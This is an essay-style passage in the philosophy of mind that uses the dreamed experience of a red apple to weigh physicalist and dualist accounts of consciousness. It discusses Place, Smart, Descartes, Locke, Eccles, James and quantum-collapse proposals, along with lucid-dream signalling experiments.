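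Nir and Tononi favour the opposite direction, from memories and abstract thoughts towards sensory detail, as in imagination. Part of their evidence is that children under seven reported a dream after only 20 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep, compared with 80 to 90 per cent in adults. The children who reported the most dreams were those best at copying patterns with coloured blocks, not those with the best language skills. Both sides place the origin of dreams in the brain, but *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (2025) notes that there is still no consensus on the neural correlates of dreaming.

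### Simulation and prediction

The philosopher and neuroscientist Antti Revonsuo bases a general view of consciousness on these findings. In a summary of his work for the University of Skövde, he describes consciousness as a higher level of biological organisation in the brain. It takes the form of a "world-simulation", which people mistake for the real world both in dreams and when awake. On this view, the senses keep the simulation matched to the surroundings during waking perception, but it runs without them in dreams. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019), the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Jennifer Windt also defend the view that dreaming is a simulation constructed inside the brain.

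Revonsuo makes good sense of dreams but does not use them to prove physicalism. *Dreaming as a model system for consciousness research* (2010) calls the claim that consciousness is a biological phenomenon in the brain a "philosophical assumption". Someone who doubts that assumption could accept that dreams simulate a world and still ask what the simulation consists of.

Predictive accounts of perception describe how one system might do both jobs. On these accounts the brain holds a model of the world and uses it to generate predictions about incoming signals. It compares the predictions with the signals that arrive, and the difference, called prediction error, corrects the model. In the simplest version:

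perceived value = predicted value + *w* × (sensed value − predicted value)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the signals are more reliable. Suppose the apple is 40 centimetres from the edge of the table in the woman's model, while signals from her eyes indicate 50. In good light *w* might be 0.8, and she sees the apple at 48 centimetres. In a dream *w* is close to zero, so she sees whatever the model generates. Signals from her eyes then barely correct the model, so the apple can turn into a ball or the kitchen into a railway station. This may be why dream scenes change so abruptly.

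The injuries to the colour area fit this account because they suggest that seeing and dreaming share brain mechanisms. The finding that sounds reach the sleeping cortex without the usual feedback fits it too. But correction does not stop entirely during sleep. *Automatic Sensory Predictions* (2021) reports that EEG signs of auditory prediction appear in REM sleep much as they do in waking, while researchers still debate whether they occur in NREM sleep. The sleeping brain may register that a sound was unexpected without changing the dream to match.

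A harder problem is that an uncorrected model could generate almost anything, so few dreams could count against the account. Domhoff (2011) offers a rival account, which explains dreaming by a brain network that is also active when people daydream or let their minds wander. The choice between the two accounts matters less to the argument about physicalism than it may seem, because both would explain why a dream contains an apple but not, by themselves, why dreaming of one feels like anything.

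### Sensations without a source in waking life

People who are awake sometimes have sensations without an outside stimulus, as expected if the brain can produce sensations by itself. They can describe these sensations as they happen, so this evidence does not depend on what a sleeper remembers.

Electrical stimulation, as in Penfield's operations, is the most direct case because the surgeon changes the brain's activity and leaves the sense organs alone. Stimulating the visual cortex tends to produce simple flashes, but stimulation deep in the temporal lobe can, as Nir and Tononi note, produce "dream-like" experiences while the patient remains aware of the operating room or ward. This is good evidence that brain activity can cause a sensation with no matching input, though the stimulation may only work if the rest of the brain is working too.

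Most people who lose an arm or a leg go on feeling it, often in a definite position and sometimes in pain. A missing foot sends no signals, so the feeling of a foot must have some other source. That source may not be the brain alone, because the cut nerves in the stump can still fire. Numbing those nerves relieves phantom pain in some patients but not in others. Signals from these nerves may help to start the sensation, but the person feels toes even though the signals come from the stump.

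The hallucinations that can follow loss of sight are the closest parallel to a visual dream. In 1760 the Genevan naturalist Charles Bonnet described how his grandfather, whose sight was failing, saw people, birds and carriages that were not there. Doctors now call this Charles Bonnet syndrome, and those who have it generally know that the figures are unreal. In 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues scanned the brains of people with the condition while they hallucinated. Coloured hallucinations coincided with activity in the visual area for colour, and hallucinated faces with activity in an area that responds to faces. The dreamed apple would need only the same kind of activity in a sleeping brain.

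Dreams probably still depend on past sensory input. Nir and Tononi report that people who go blind after the age of about five to seven keep visual dreams for life, while those who go blind earlier seem to have none, although researchers dispute this. A brain may need to learn to see before it can produce visual sensations without input from the eyes.

### Place and Smart on the dreamed apple

A defender of the object version can accept all these findings and still ask where the red is. A surgeon who opened the woman's skull during the dream would not find an apple-red patch in her visual cortex.

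*Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (Place, 1956) answers an argument of this kind. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had traced the effects of sunlight from the eye to the cortex. He found each step intelligible until the last, when a self sees a bright disc in the sky and nothing about the disc hints at a brain. Sherrington concluded that there were two series of events, one physical and one mental. Place thinks this conclusion rests on a simple mistake, which he calls the *phenomenological fallacy*. The mistake is to suppose that people who describe how things look to them are describing objects on "a peculiar sort of internal cinema or television screen". On that view, someone who reports a green after-image is reporting a green thing, and since there is none in the room or the brain, physics could not account for it.

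Place traces the mistake to a wrong idea of how people learn to describe their experiences. Children learn the word "red" from things like apples and buses, not from inner colours, and only later learn to say that something looks red when it may not be. They are then describing an experience by referring to the things that usually cause it. When the woman says at breakfast that she saw something red in her dream, she means that she had the sort of experience she normally has when looking at something red, which can be true even if nothing red was there.

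Smart makes this idea more exact. On his analysis, a person who reports an orange after-image is saying roughly that there is "something going on which is like what is going on when" he is awake, with his eyes open, and really sees an orange in good light. Smart calls these words *topic-neutral* because they leave open what the something is. He compares the report to a man's statement that someone is in the room. If that person is the doctor, the man has reported the doctor's presence, even if he has never heard of doctors. Similarly, the woman would be reporting that something went on in her last night that was like what goes on when she is awake and sees a red apple in good light. That something may be a brain process, and she can report it without knowing anything about brains.

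Smart also insists that he identifies the *experience*, not the after-image, with a brain process. He writes that trees and wallpaper can be green, "but not the experience of seeing or imagining ...". So he would expect the surgeon to find no red patch. The object version is right that neither the bedroom nor the brain contains a dreamed apple, but its premise that there must be one somewhere is false.

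Another reason to doubt that dreamed things are objects is that they don't seem to have properties in the way objects do. A real apple either has a leaf on its stalk or doesn't, but the woman may have dreamed of an apple without dreaming that it had a leaf or that it lacked one. A friend in a dream can have her mother's face, and lucid dreamers report that they cannot focus on the fine detail of what they see. This is puzzling if dreamed things exist and have properties as real apples do, but it is what we would expect if "a dreamed apple" is only a way of describing an experience. A believer in sense data can reply that the leaf was there and the dreamer failed to notice it, but sense data are supposed to be exactly as they appear.

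### The felt redness that remains

Dualists have challenged both parts of this answer. The psychiatrist John Smythies, replying to Place, claimed that people could learn words for their private images directly, without first learning words for things like apples. Smart doubts this because a teacher needs some public way to tell when a pupil has used a word wrongly. Even if Smythies were right about teaching, the images would not have to be objects with colours of their own.

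The more serious objection came from the philosopher Max Black. Even if there was no red object and the woman's experience was a brain process, she still recognised the experience as one of red, not green, without any knowledge of her neurons. It seems she must have recognised it by some property, most obviously its phenomenal character, which is how the red looked to her. If that property is not physical, brain processes have non-physical properties, and property dualism is true. Smart calls this the objection he is "least confident of having satisfactorily met".

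He replies that people can report that two things are alike without being able to say how. Everyday life offers some support for this. Someone may see at once that two strangers are sisters but be unable to say which features they share. Those features affect the observer, who cannot describe them. In the same way, a physical property shared by the woman's two experiences could lead her to call them alike, although all she can say about the property is that it is the one she has when she sees red.

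This reply shows that the ability to sort experiences does not require non-physical properties, but it is less convincing about what the woman seems to know. She seems to be directly aware of the way in which her dream was like seeing an apple, not just of the fact that the two were alike in some way. Physicalists can answer that she is directly aware of a property of her brain without recognising it as one. Whether that answer is enough depends on the explanatory gap, the apparent failure of physical facts to explain why a brain state feels as it does.

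Smart thinks no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, because both predict the same behaviour and brain activity. He compares epiphenomenalism to the naturalist Philip Gosse's theory that God created the earth about 6,000 years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. Gosse's theory fits all the evidence but leaves a vast number of facts unexplained. Smart thinks dualism does too, because it adds laws that connect billions of neurons to each sensation, so he prefers his own, simpler theory. A dream report cannot settle the choice, because topic-neutral reports are as compatible with a soul as with a brain.

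Black's objection, unlike the object version, does not depend on dreams. When the woman sees the apple at noon, her experience also has a felt redness that a surgeon would not find in her brain. A dream only makes the question about the experience easier to notice, because there is no apple that the redness could seem to belong to.

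## The interactionist position: a mind that works with the brain

Dualists can hold that felt redness is non-physical and still accept that it occurs only with the brain's involvement. Interactionists, who think that mind and brain act on each other, expect the woman's brain to be active while she dreams of an apple, and expect damage to her colour area to take the red out of her dreams. They can therefore accept nearly all the evidence from sleep that physicalists cite. But they have to explain what the mind adds to the brain's work, and how a non-physical mind can affect a brain made of ordinary matter.

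### Descartes on the cause of dreams

Descartes thought dreams have a bodily cause. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), he describes the nerves as tubes containing thin threads and a very fine, fast-moving fluid called the "animal spirits". Despite their name, the spirits are ordinary matter from the blood. Light from an apple moves the threads of the optic nerves, which alters the flow of spirits around a small gland deep in the brain, now called the pineal gland. The gland's movement gives the soul a sensation. When the soul wants to pick up the apple, it moves the gland, and the spirits flow to the muscles of the arm.

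Descartes chose the pineal gland because every other part of the brain seemed to come in pairs. He reasoned that since we see one apple with two eyes, the two images must merge somewhere before they reach the soul, and he could find no other place where that might happen.

According to Descartes, the pineal gland moves in a dream without input from the eyes. Animal spirits wandering through the brain reach the traces of earlier impressions, which are pores that open easily because spirits have passed through them before. The gland then moves much as it would if an apple were there, and the soul sees one. Descartes holds that chance movements of this kind can present to the soul anything that the nerves can, though usually less vividly. He thinks the dreamer may be wrong about the apple but cannot be wrong about her emotions, so if she feels sad in the dream, she really is sad.

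Descartes's anatomy is mistaken. The pineal gland secretes the hormone melatonin, and patients can still see and feel after surgeons have removed it. But his outline, in which the brain's own activity revives stored traces while the eyes are shut, is close to what many neuroscientists believe today. He differs from physicalists about the last step, where a movement in the brain causes a sensation in the soul. Dreams could hardly be his evidence for that step. In this work he attributes thought to the soul because, he says, we have no conception of a body thinking.

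### Locke on dreamless sleep

Descartes also believed that thinking is the soul's essence, so a soul must think for as long as it exists, even during sleep. John Locke disputed this in *Of Ideas*, the second book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), arguing that the soul perceives only some of the time, just as the body moves only some of the time. He held that whether a man thought last night is a question of fact. A definition of the soul cannot settle it, he argued, because the same method could prove that his watch had thought all night.

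Locke's evidence against a constantly thinking soul is that people woken from sound sleep often report nothing. Defenders could reply that the soul thinks but the sleeper forgets, because memory needs traces in the brain and a soul thinking on its own at night would leave none. Locke answers that if the soul can think without the body, it is reasonable to suppose that it can remember without it too.

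Locke then turns to the dreams people do remember, and his argument here applies directly to Tertullian and Athanasius. If the soul worked without the body at night, its thoughts should be at least as rational as they are by day. Dreams are mostly frivolous and incoherent, which would imply that the soul owes its rationality to the body. A soul working alone should also sometimes bring back an idea that did not come from the senses. But Locke observes that dreams consist of "the waking man's ideas", oddly put together. People who went blind very early appear to have no visual dreams, and if researchers are right about this, it is what he would have expected.

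The hymn writer and philosopher Isaac Watts defended the other side, arguing that a sleeper may be conscious of a thought as it arises and forget it a moment later. Forgetting a dream therefore does not prove that there was no dream. This is correct, and anyone who has remembered a dream on waking and soon lost it has some evidence for it. But it shows only that Locke's sleepers may have been dreaming.

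An interactionist can accept Locke's point. John Eccles, the neurophysiologist whose remark about dream content is the basis of the content version, did so. In a filmed lecture, *Brain, Speech and Consciousness*, he says that sleep interrupts the stream of consciousness. In another, *The Brain Mind Problem as a Frontier* (1975), he tells his audience that they wake up as the same selves after hours of unconsciousness. On this view, experience needs both the mind and a suitably active brain, and the brain is not suitably active in dreamless sleep. Waking as the same person is not evidence of a soul, since the sleeper's brain and its memories persist through the night.

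### Popper and Eccles: a mind that reads the cortex

Eccles and the philosopher Karl Popper gave interactionism its most detailed modern form in *The Self and its Brain* (1977). Eccles's chapter on *The Self-conscious Mind and the Brain* calls the theory "a very strong dualism" and develops it especially for human beings. It places the meeting of mind and brain in a "liaison area" of the cortex, chiefly in the dominant hemisphere, which is the left in most people. The evidence for this location came from patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. These patients can usually describe what they see with the left half but not what they see with the right.

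The theory's basic unit is the module, a group of many hundreds of cortical cells that act together in a pattern. Lennard's *Self-Conscious Mind* reprints Eccles's summary, in which the mind scans the modules in the liaison area from moment to moment. It selects some according to its interests, which is how Eccles explains attention, and combines what it has selected into one experience. It also changes the modules' patterns of firing, and the changed patterns can move the body.

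Different parts of the cortex process the apple's colour, shape and position, yet the woman sees one red, round apple on a table. Eccles could not find anything in the brain that combined these features, so he concluded that the mind did. Descartes thought the two images of an apple merged in a gland before they reached the soul, whereas Eccles thought the soul merged them.

The hypothesis implies that during a dream the modules become active without input from the eyes, and that the mind reads them as it does in waking life. It therefore predicts activity in the liaison area whenever someone dreams. It also seems to predict that nobody will have a detailed visual dream while the visual modules are inactive. A physicalist would predict the same, so finding the activity cannot favour either side.

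Roger Sperry, who had studied the patients with divided brains, thought Eccles had drawn the wrong conclusion. In *Mind-Brain Interaction* (1980), he agrees that conscious experience affects what neurons do, and that the unity of experience does not come from any single unified event in the brain. But he denies that this requires a separate mind. When a wheel rolls downhill, the movement of the whole wheel carries every atom in it along, whatever the atom would have done by itself. Sperry thinks a train of thought governs the firing of neurons in a similar way. The thought is a property of the whole active brain, so it could not exist without one. The theory of interaction does not support Popper and Eccles's further beliefs, such as Eccles's view that the self survives death.

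Sperry's wheel shows that a whole can govern its parts without being a second thing. The wheel's roll follows from its atoms, their arrangement and the slope. Sperry's statement that mental forces never break the laws of physiology suggests he believed that thoughts follow from neurons in the same way. If so, many physicalists would agree with him, although he rejected the label. If not, he faces the same problems about physical causes as Eccles.

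The inner reader creates its own difficulty, because a mind that scans, selects and interprets already has the abilities that a theory of perception should explain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who reviewed the book in 1979, later argued against inner observers in general in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). A dualist can answer that every theory takes something as basic, as physics does with electric charge, and that experience may be basic too. That answer is reasonable for the sensation of red but much weaker for attention, because researchers can study how brain cells favour one stimulus over another without assuming an inner reader.

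### How a mind might alter a synapse

In 1977 the theory did not specify what the mind does to a module. Eccles proposed an answer in the 1980s, and in 1992 he and the physicist Friedrich Beck made it more precise.

Eccles explains that a typical large cell in the cortex receives signals through about 10,000 synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. The sending side of each synapse has a small swelling that contains packets of a chemical transmitter, with 5,000 to 10,000 molecules in each packet. About 30 to 50 packets sit ready at the membrane. When an impulse arrives, the swelling releases at most one packet, and the chance that it releases one is usually half or less.

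Eccles suggests that the mind raises or lowers the probability that an arriving impulse will release a packet, but never makes a silent cell fire. One packet is far too little to affect behaviour, so the mind would have to act on thousands of synapses on one cell, and on many cells with similar functions. These cells would then excite others.

He chose this point of contact because he thought quantum mechanics left room for it. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more exactly a particle's position is fixed, the less exact its velocity is. Eccles uses the relation in this form, where *m* is the mass and ħ is a constant of nature:

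uncertainty in position × uncertainty in velocity ≈ ħ / *m*

A whole packet is too heavy for quantum uncertainty to matter. Its mass is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ grams, so if its position is fixed to within a nanometre, its velocity is uncertain by only about a third of a nanometre per tenth of a millisecond. But Eccles argues that a release requires only a tiny patch of membrane to open, with about a thirtieth of that mass. The patch's velocity would be uncertain by about 10 nanometres per tenth of a millisecond, which is enough to matter for a membrane 10 nanometres thick.

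The calculation leaves out heat. At body temperature, random jostling gives an object of that mass a typical speed of about two metres per second, some 20,000 times the quantum figure. Any quantum effect on the patch as a whole would be lost in that noise. Beck and Eccles's later model avoids the problem by using a much lighter trigger, a small rearrangement inside the molecules at the release site. This can occur by tunnelling, in which a particle crosses an energy barrier that it could not cross under classical physics. The mind is supposed to make tunnelling momentarily more likely. The model is more physically plausible, but it does not show that real synapses work this way or that anything mental affects them.

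Eccles thought brain scans supplied evidence that the mind acts on the brain. When people concentrated on a fingertip and waited for a faint touch that never came, blood flow increased in the part of the cortex that handles touch on the finger. He concluded that attention had activated this part, and that the identity theory could not explain this because it allows only neurons to activate other neurons. Blood flow also increased in the frontal part of the brain, and Eccles admitted that this area may have activated the touch area. An identity theorist can reply that the frontal activity was part of the attending, in which case one brain process caused another and the scans do not show a mind acting from outside the brain.

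Eccles's theory predicts that consciousness will disappear if the cortex falls silent, and will not return unless the cortex becomes active again. This is because the mind can only alter the effect of impulses that are already arriving, so it loses contact with the brain when there are none. As evidence, Eccles cites coma after injuries to the midbrain, which normally keeps the cortex active. A vivid experience during complete cortical silence would count against his theory as much as against physicalism.

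His distinctive prediction is that if two brains are in exactly the same physical state and receive the same impulses, but only one of the two people is concentrating, their synapses should release transmitter at different average rates. Nobody can set up that comparison in living human brains.

### James on brains that transmit experience

William James, the psychologist and philosopher, had earlier proposed a looser connection between mind and brain. In *Human Immortality*, a lecture published in 1898, he accepts for the sake of argument that thought is a function of the brain and asks whether it follows that thought ends when the brain dies. He replies that "function" can mean several things. A kettle produces steam, a crossbow's trigger releases force already stored in the bow, and a coloured glass transmits and colours light that comes from elsewhere. He suggests that the brain may,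 like the glass, let through consciousness that already exists and shape it into a particular person's experience.

James's proposal that the brain transmits consciousness fits the ordinary facts about sleep. He supposes that the barrier to thought is lowest when the brain is fully active, and that in heavy sleep only occasional thoughts pass through. An injury to the colour area would distort what the brain transmits, and Penfield's electrodes would alter it briefly. James believes that such facts cannot show whether the brain produces or transmits consciousness, because science observes only that consciousness and brain activity change together. He considers the choice between the two views metaphysical, and neither side can describe the process it proposes.

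He is right that correlation alone cannot distinguish between the two. But the comparison with coloured glass becomes less convincing the more the brain determines what a person experiences. White light contains red before it reaches a red window. If the woman's sensation of red also existed before her brain transmitted it, the source must contain every colour, itch and taste that anyone has ever experienced. If her brain gave the sensation its redness, then her brain produced the quality whose origin is in dispute.

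Some observations could still distinguish production from transmission. Sperry points out that a television's programmes come from a studio, while the brain largely makes its own. Engineers who had never heard of broadcasting could discover that a television receives a signal, because nothing inside it accounts for the changes in the picture, and a metal shield can block the signal. Similarly, a brain that received something from outside should show activity that its earlier state, its sensory input and chance do not explain. James's theory requires such activity at least when people talk about what came through, because the brain has to move their lips.

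As evidence for transmission, James offered knowledge that could not have come through the senses. He was convinced that some reports of mediums and of apparitions at the moment of a death were true, and he thought they fitted transmission better. A dream containing many exact, unguessable facts about a distant event would be impressive evidence of the same sort. But people remember dreams that come true and forget the rest, and researchers have not produced such evidence in an experiment that other laboratories can reliably repeat. Even a confirmed case would show only that information had reached the person by an unknown route.

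James quotes Immanuel Kant's suggestion that the body restricts our purely spiritual life. This version of the theory, in which the brain mainly holds consciousness back, makes the bolder prediction that experience should sometimes grow richer as brain activity fails. James's account of sleep implies the opposite, so evidence for one version should not be used to support the other.

### Elisabeth's question

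An early objection to interactionism came from Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, who wrote to Descartes in May 1643 to ask how a soul that only thinks could move the body's spirits. She reasoned that one thing moves another by pushing it, which requires contact and a surface. Descartes had said that the soul takes up no space, so it could not have a surface or touch anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes replied that mind and body form a genuine union. He thought people understand this union through everyday life, not by picturing one object striking another. Elisabeth wrote back that she would find it easier to accept that the soul is material than to see how an immaterial thing could move a body.

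Later physics has weakened her objection as she stated it. The sun pulls on the earth without touching it, and the most basic laws of physics describe what affects what without explaining why it must. Interactionists can say that minds affect brains by a law of that kind.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a version of the objection that this reply does not answer. Suppose two people fire identical guns at the same moment and two targets fall. The positions of the guns and targets and the paths of the bullets determine which shot hit which target. If two minds without positions both decide to raise an arm, something else must connect each decision to one body and not the other. A dualist may answer that a basic law ties each mind to one brain, or that minds do have locations. The first answer requires laws about individual minds, which would be unlike any other known law, and the second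 gives up part of what Descartes meant by a mind. Eccles's theory has the same problem, because it uses the physicist Henry Margenau's idea that the mind resembles a field, and Margenau adds that this field need not have a definite position in space.

### The causal argument

Many philosophers find a different objection more serious because it does not depend on how minds cause things. It uses causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. David Papineau gives a standard version in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002):

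1. Conscious events have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect is fully caused by earlier physical events.
3. The physical effects of conscious events do not always have two separate, sufficient causes.
4. Therefore, conscious events are physical.

Suppose the woman says at breakfast, "I dreamed of a red apple." Her words are movements of air, so if closure is true, a chain of physical causes running from events during the night through her brain and throat is enough to produce them. If her sensation of red was not physical, it either did nothing to bring about the sentence or was a second, unneeded cause, and either way she would have said the same words even if she had felt nothing.

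The reasoning is valid, so a dualist must reject a premise. Epiphenomenalists reject the first and accept that sensations have no effects. Someone who rejects the third must suppose that every conscious action has two causes, each sufficient by itself, like a death from two bullets when either would have killed. It is hard to see why this would happen every time. Interactionists reject the second premise.

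The causal closure of the physical world is not obvious, and nobody has proved it. The main evidence for it is that physiologists have explained more and more of what nerve cells do by ordinary chemistry and electricity, without finding an effect that needed a mental cause. This is good inductive evidence, but it is incomplete because no one has traced every cause of a spoken sentence through a living brain. Dream research adds little, since most recordings of sleepers are too coarse to reveal a small non-physical influence at some synapses.

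The physicist Henry Stapp disputes the second premise. In *Searle's "Dualism Revisited"* (2008), he writes that correlations between brain activity and experience cannot show which causes which. He also argues that closure is a feature of classical physics, which does not correctly describe the brain. Nerve endings release transmitter when calcium ions flow into them, and Stapp holds that quantum uncertainty strongly affects particles as small as these ions.

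Quantum physics threatens closure as it stands, since most physicists think some events have no sufficient cause, only probabilities. But a physicalist can restate the premise to say that earlier physical events fix the *probability* of every physical effect. The interactionist then faces a dilemma. If the mind changes those probabilities, as Eccles proposed, brains depart from the rules of quantum mechanics, and an experiment could in principle detect this. If the mind leaves them unchanged, it seems to make no difference.

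Stapp tries to avoid both outcomes. In the mathematician John von Neumann's formulation of quantum mechanics, someone must first put a particular question to nature, and the theory then gives the probability of each answer. No physical process in the theory determines the question, and Stapp assigns that choice to the conscious mind. By asking the same question in rapid succession, the mind could hold a pattern of brain activity in place, because frequent measurement can stop a quantum system from changing. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect and have observed it in atoms.

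This would give the mind something to do without altering the probabilities. But it depends on an interpretation of quantum mechanics that many physicists reject, and on delicate quantum states in a warm, wet brain. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that interactions with surrounding particles would destroy such states in a neuron within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Stapp answers that these interactions still leave several possible outcomes without selecting one. Even if he is right, it does not follow that a conscious choice selects the outcome.

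### Conservation of energy

Critics also object that a non-physical mind would have to add energy to the brain, which would violate the conservation of energy. Eccles tries to make his theory consistent with conservation. Following Margenau, he says that the mind acts like a field of probability, which carries no energy. In his account, the brain supplies whatever energy a change requires, and the mind only affects which change occurs.

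Alin Cucu and J. Brian Pitts reject this kind of answer in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (2019). They argue that dualists should accept that energy is not conserved where minds act, citing a theorem Emmy Noether published in 1918 that links conservation laws to symmetries. Roughly, energy is conserved if the laws governing a system do not change with time. A mind that intervened only at some moments would break that symmetry in the brain, so the theorem would give no reason to expect conservation there.

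Physicists also apply conservation region by region. For any small part of the brain:

rate of increase in energy + rate at which energy flows out = rate at which outside influences add energy

If only physical things exist and the left side of the equation counts all of them, the right side is zero. Interactionists say the right side is sometimes not zero inside a brain, which would not affect the energy in a distant star or a laboratory flask. Insisting that it must be zero everywhere assumes that nothing non-physical acts on matter, which interactionists deny.

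Cucu and Pitts show that the law of energy conservation alone cannot refute dualism. But their reply leaves the theory more open to refutation by evidence, because it implies that energy should appear or disappear in brains and nowhere else. They accept this, and think a fair objection would come from studying the brain. The brain uses roughly 20 watts, so measurements of its total energy use would miss the tiny amounts that might be enough to trigger a synapse. Researchers would need to measure the energy at individual synapses. They would also need to know beforehand how large the mind's contribution should be, so that they could tell when to stop looking, but no interactionist has supplied a figure.

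### Consciousness and quantum collapse

In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, David Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen develop a more precise account of how consciousness could affect matter. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combined state in which a particle has no single definite position. Measurements nevertheless give definite results, and physicists disagree about why. Chalmers and McQueen explore the idea that consciousness causes a superposition to collapse into a definite state.

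To make the idea testable, they combine a mathematical theory of collapse with integrated information theory, which measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. The more the states in a superposition differ in the amount or pattern of this integration, the faster the superposition should collapse. Both a physicalist and a dualist could accept the equations, but a dualist can add that a non-physical property of experience causes the collapse and so affects the physical world.

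The quantum Zeno effect, which Stapp wants to use, is a problem for the idea that consciousness collapses quantum states. If consciousness immediately and completely collapsed every superposition of conscious states, it would act like a continuous measurement and freeze those states. A brain could then never pass from dreamless sleep into a dream. Sleepers do begin to dream, so the simplest version of the idea must be false. Chalmers and McQueen therefore prefer versions in which collapse takes time.

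They suggest that experiments with quantum computers could test these versions. The superpositions of a highly integrated computer should collapse sooner than those of an equally large computer with little integration. This result would support a link between integration and collapse, but showing that experience was responsible would require further argument. The theory predicts that a dreaming brain affects quantum states in the same way as a waking brain with the same integration, and it does not suggest that a dream could occur without a brain.

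## Whether dreams are experiences, and whether they resemble waking sensations

Tertullian, Descartes and today's physicalists disagree about what causes a dream, but they all assume that the woman who dreamed of a red apple had a sensation during the night. Her evidence is what she remembers after waking. If her memory is wrong, dualists and physicalists have been explaining something that never happened. A less radical possibility is that she did have an experience, but it was more like picturing an apple than seeing one.

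### Malcolm on telling a dream

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in the 1950s that dreams are not experiences. He began by arguing that anyone who is conscious in any way is, by definition, not sound asleep. Since he also thought that people dream while sound asleep, he concluded that they are not conscious when they dream.

This seems to conflict with what people say, such as "I was terrified in my dream". Malcolm replied that a man who climbed a mountain in a dream did not necessarily climb one while asleep, and likewise a man who felt afraid in a dream did not necessarily feel afraid while asleep. The comparison is weak because climbing requires a moving body and a mountain, and fear requires neither. The man's body stayed in bed, so we know he climbed nothing, but he could still have felt afraid.

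The second part of Malcolm's argument is that nothing can confirm a dream report, whereas other passengers can often confirm that someone was frightened on a plane. Malcolm held that the report is the only criterion for whether a dream occurred, so he thought a scientist who says that a sleeper must have dreamed because she was in REM sleep has given the word "dream" a new meaning. He also dismissed sleep-talking as evidence, because he thought it showed that the person was partly awake.

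The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Malcolm. Hilary Putnam pointed out that a dictionary-maker can see that every paediatrician must be a doctor, but would find no such link in meaning between dreams and waking impressions. He doubted that philosophers could detect hidden rules of language that competent speakers miss. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor rejected Malcolm's demand for a single decisive criterion. They held that a claim can earn support from "the simplicity, plausibility, and predictive adequacy of an explanatory system as a whole". In medicine, for example, doctors first recognised tuberculosis by its symptoms and later learned to find the bacterium, even in people who felt well, but they were still talking about the same disease.

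Thomas Nagel added that even if Malcolm were right about the word "experience", this would be a fact about English, and it would not follow that nothing goes on in people's minds while they dream. Malcolm's conclusion could still be true, but these replies mean that he cannot establish it by reflection alone.

### Dennett's cassette

Daniel Dennett proposed in 1976 that dreams might be memories that the brain inserts at the moment of waking, as if loading a recorded cassette. The woman would wake up remembering a red apple, although nothing had looked red to her during the night.

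In 1861 the French scholar Alfred Maury described a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution at the guillotine. He woke to find the headboard had fallen on his neck. The dream seemed to build towards a blow he could not have foreseen, so he suggested that the whole dream had arisen as he woke.

Dennett's theory fits the basic facts about sleep stages. People report dreams after about 82 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep and 43 per cent from NREM sleep, which could be because the brain composes its cassettes mainly in REM sleep, without the sleeper being conscious of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett considered his theory simpler than the usual view, which adds a conscious showing of the dream to the unconscious work of composing it. His main point was that memory cannot show which theory is right, because the woman would remember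 the same apple either way. Researchers need evidence from before she wakes to decide between them.

### Signals from inside a dream

Lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming, can supply such evidence because the paralysis of REM sleep spares the eye muscles. In the 1970s Keith Hearne asked lucid dreamers to move their eyes in an agreed pattern once they realised they were dreaming, and Stephen LaBerge soon did the same independently. Electrodes near the eyes picked up the pattern while other recordings showed REM sleep. When the dreamers woke, they described giving the signal.

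Two such signals can mark the beginning and end of a dreamed task. Daniel Erlacher and colleagues found that some actions take slightly longer in lucid dreams than in waking life. *Smooth tracking of visual targets* (LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo, 2018) describes a man who signalled, swung his dreamed arm from side to side while watching his thumb, and signalled again after about ten seconds. He then explored the dream and woke about a minute later. A memory created when he woke could not have caused these earlier eye movements.

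Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, asked sleepers questions that they could not have known in advance. Teams in the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands tested 36 people in 57 sessions. One participant, a 19-year-old American, had previously had only two lucid dreams. During a nap he signalled that he was lucid, and the experimenters played him the problem "8 minus 6". Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice. He gave the same answer when they repeated the problem.

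Participants signalled that they were lucid in only 26 per cent of sessions, and most attempts to communicate with them failed. The teams made 158 attempts and received 29 correct answers, all from six people. About 60 per cent of attempts produced no response, and in another 18 per cent the raters could not agree on what the sleeper had signalled. But only 3 per cent produced a clearly wrong answer, so clear answers were right about six times as often as wrong. The teams also tried 379 times with sleepers who neither signalled lucidity nor reported it afterwards, and got one correct answer, a difference that random eye movements or twitches would not produce.

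The dreamers' later reports did not always match the recordings. A German participant correctly answered "4 minus 0", which the experimenters had flashed in Morse code, but on waking he said he had heard "4 plus 0". Others forgot the exchange or remembered a different sum. So reports can be wrong about details even when given straight after waking.

More recent work avoids relying on memory. Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues, in *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, taught lucid dreamers to signal with patterns of sniffs whether their dreamed eyes were open and whether they could see anything. The BIAL Foundation's *Can we understand, in real time, what is unfolding inside the dreaming mind?* (2026) reports that eleven people sent 150 signals from within their dreams, and that when they closed their dreamed eyes, the scene faded only about half the time.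 Closing one's eyes in waking life always shuts out the view, so the dreamers were probably not just reporting what they expected.

This is strong evidence against the cassette theory for lucid dreams, but some researchers doubt that the signallers are fully asleep. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* (2024) argues that signalling almost always comes with arousal and may be closer to waking up than to sleeping. But the recordings do not fit ordinary waking. Independent experts unanimously judged that the sleeper was in REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers. In LaBerge's study, the dreamers' muscles were slack and their spinal reflexes were weak. Konkoly and colleagues acknowledge that some parts of the brain may still be awake while others are in REM sleep.

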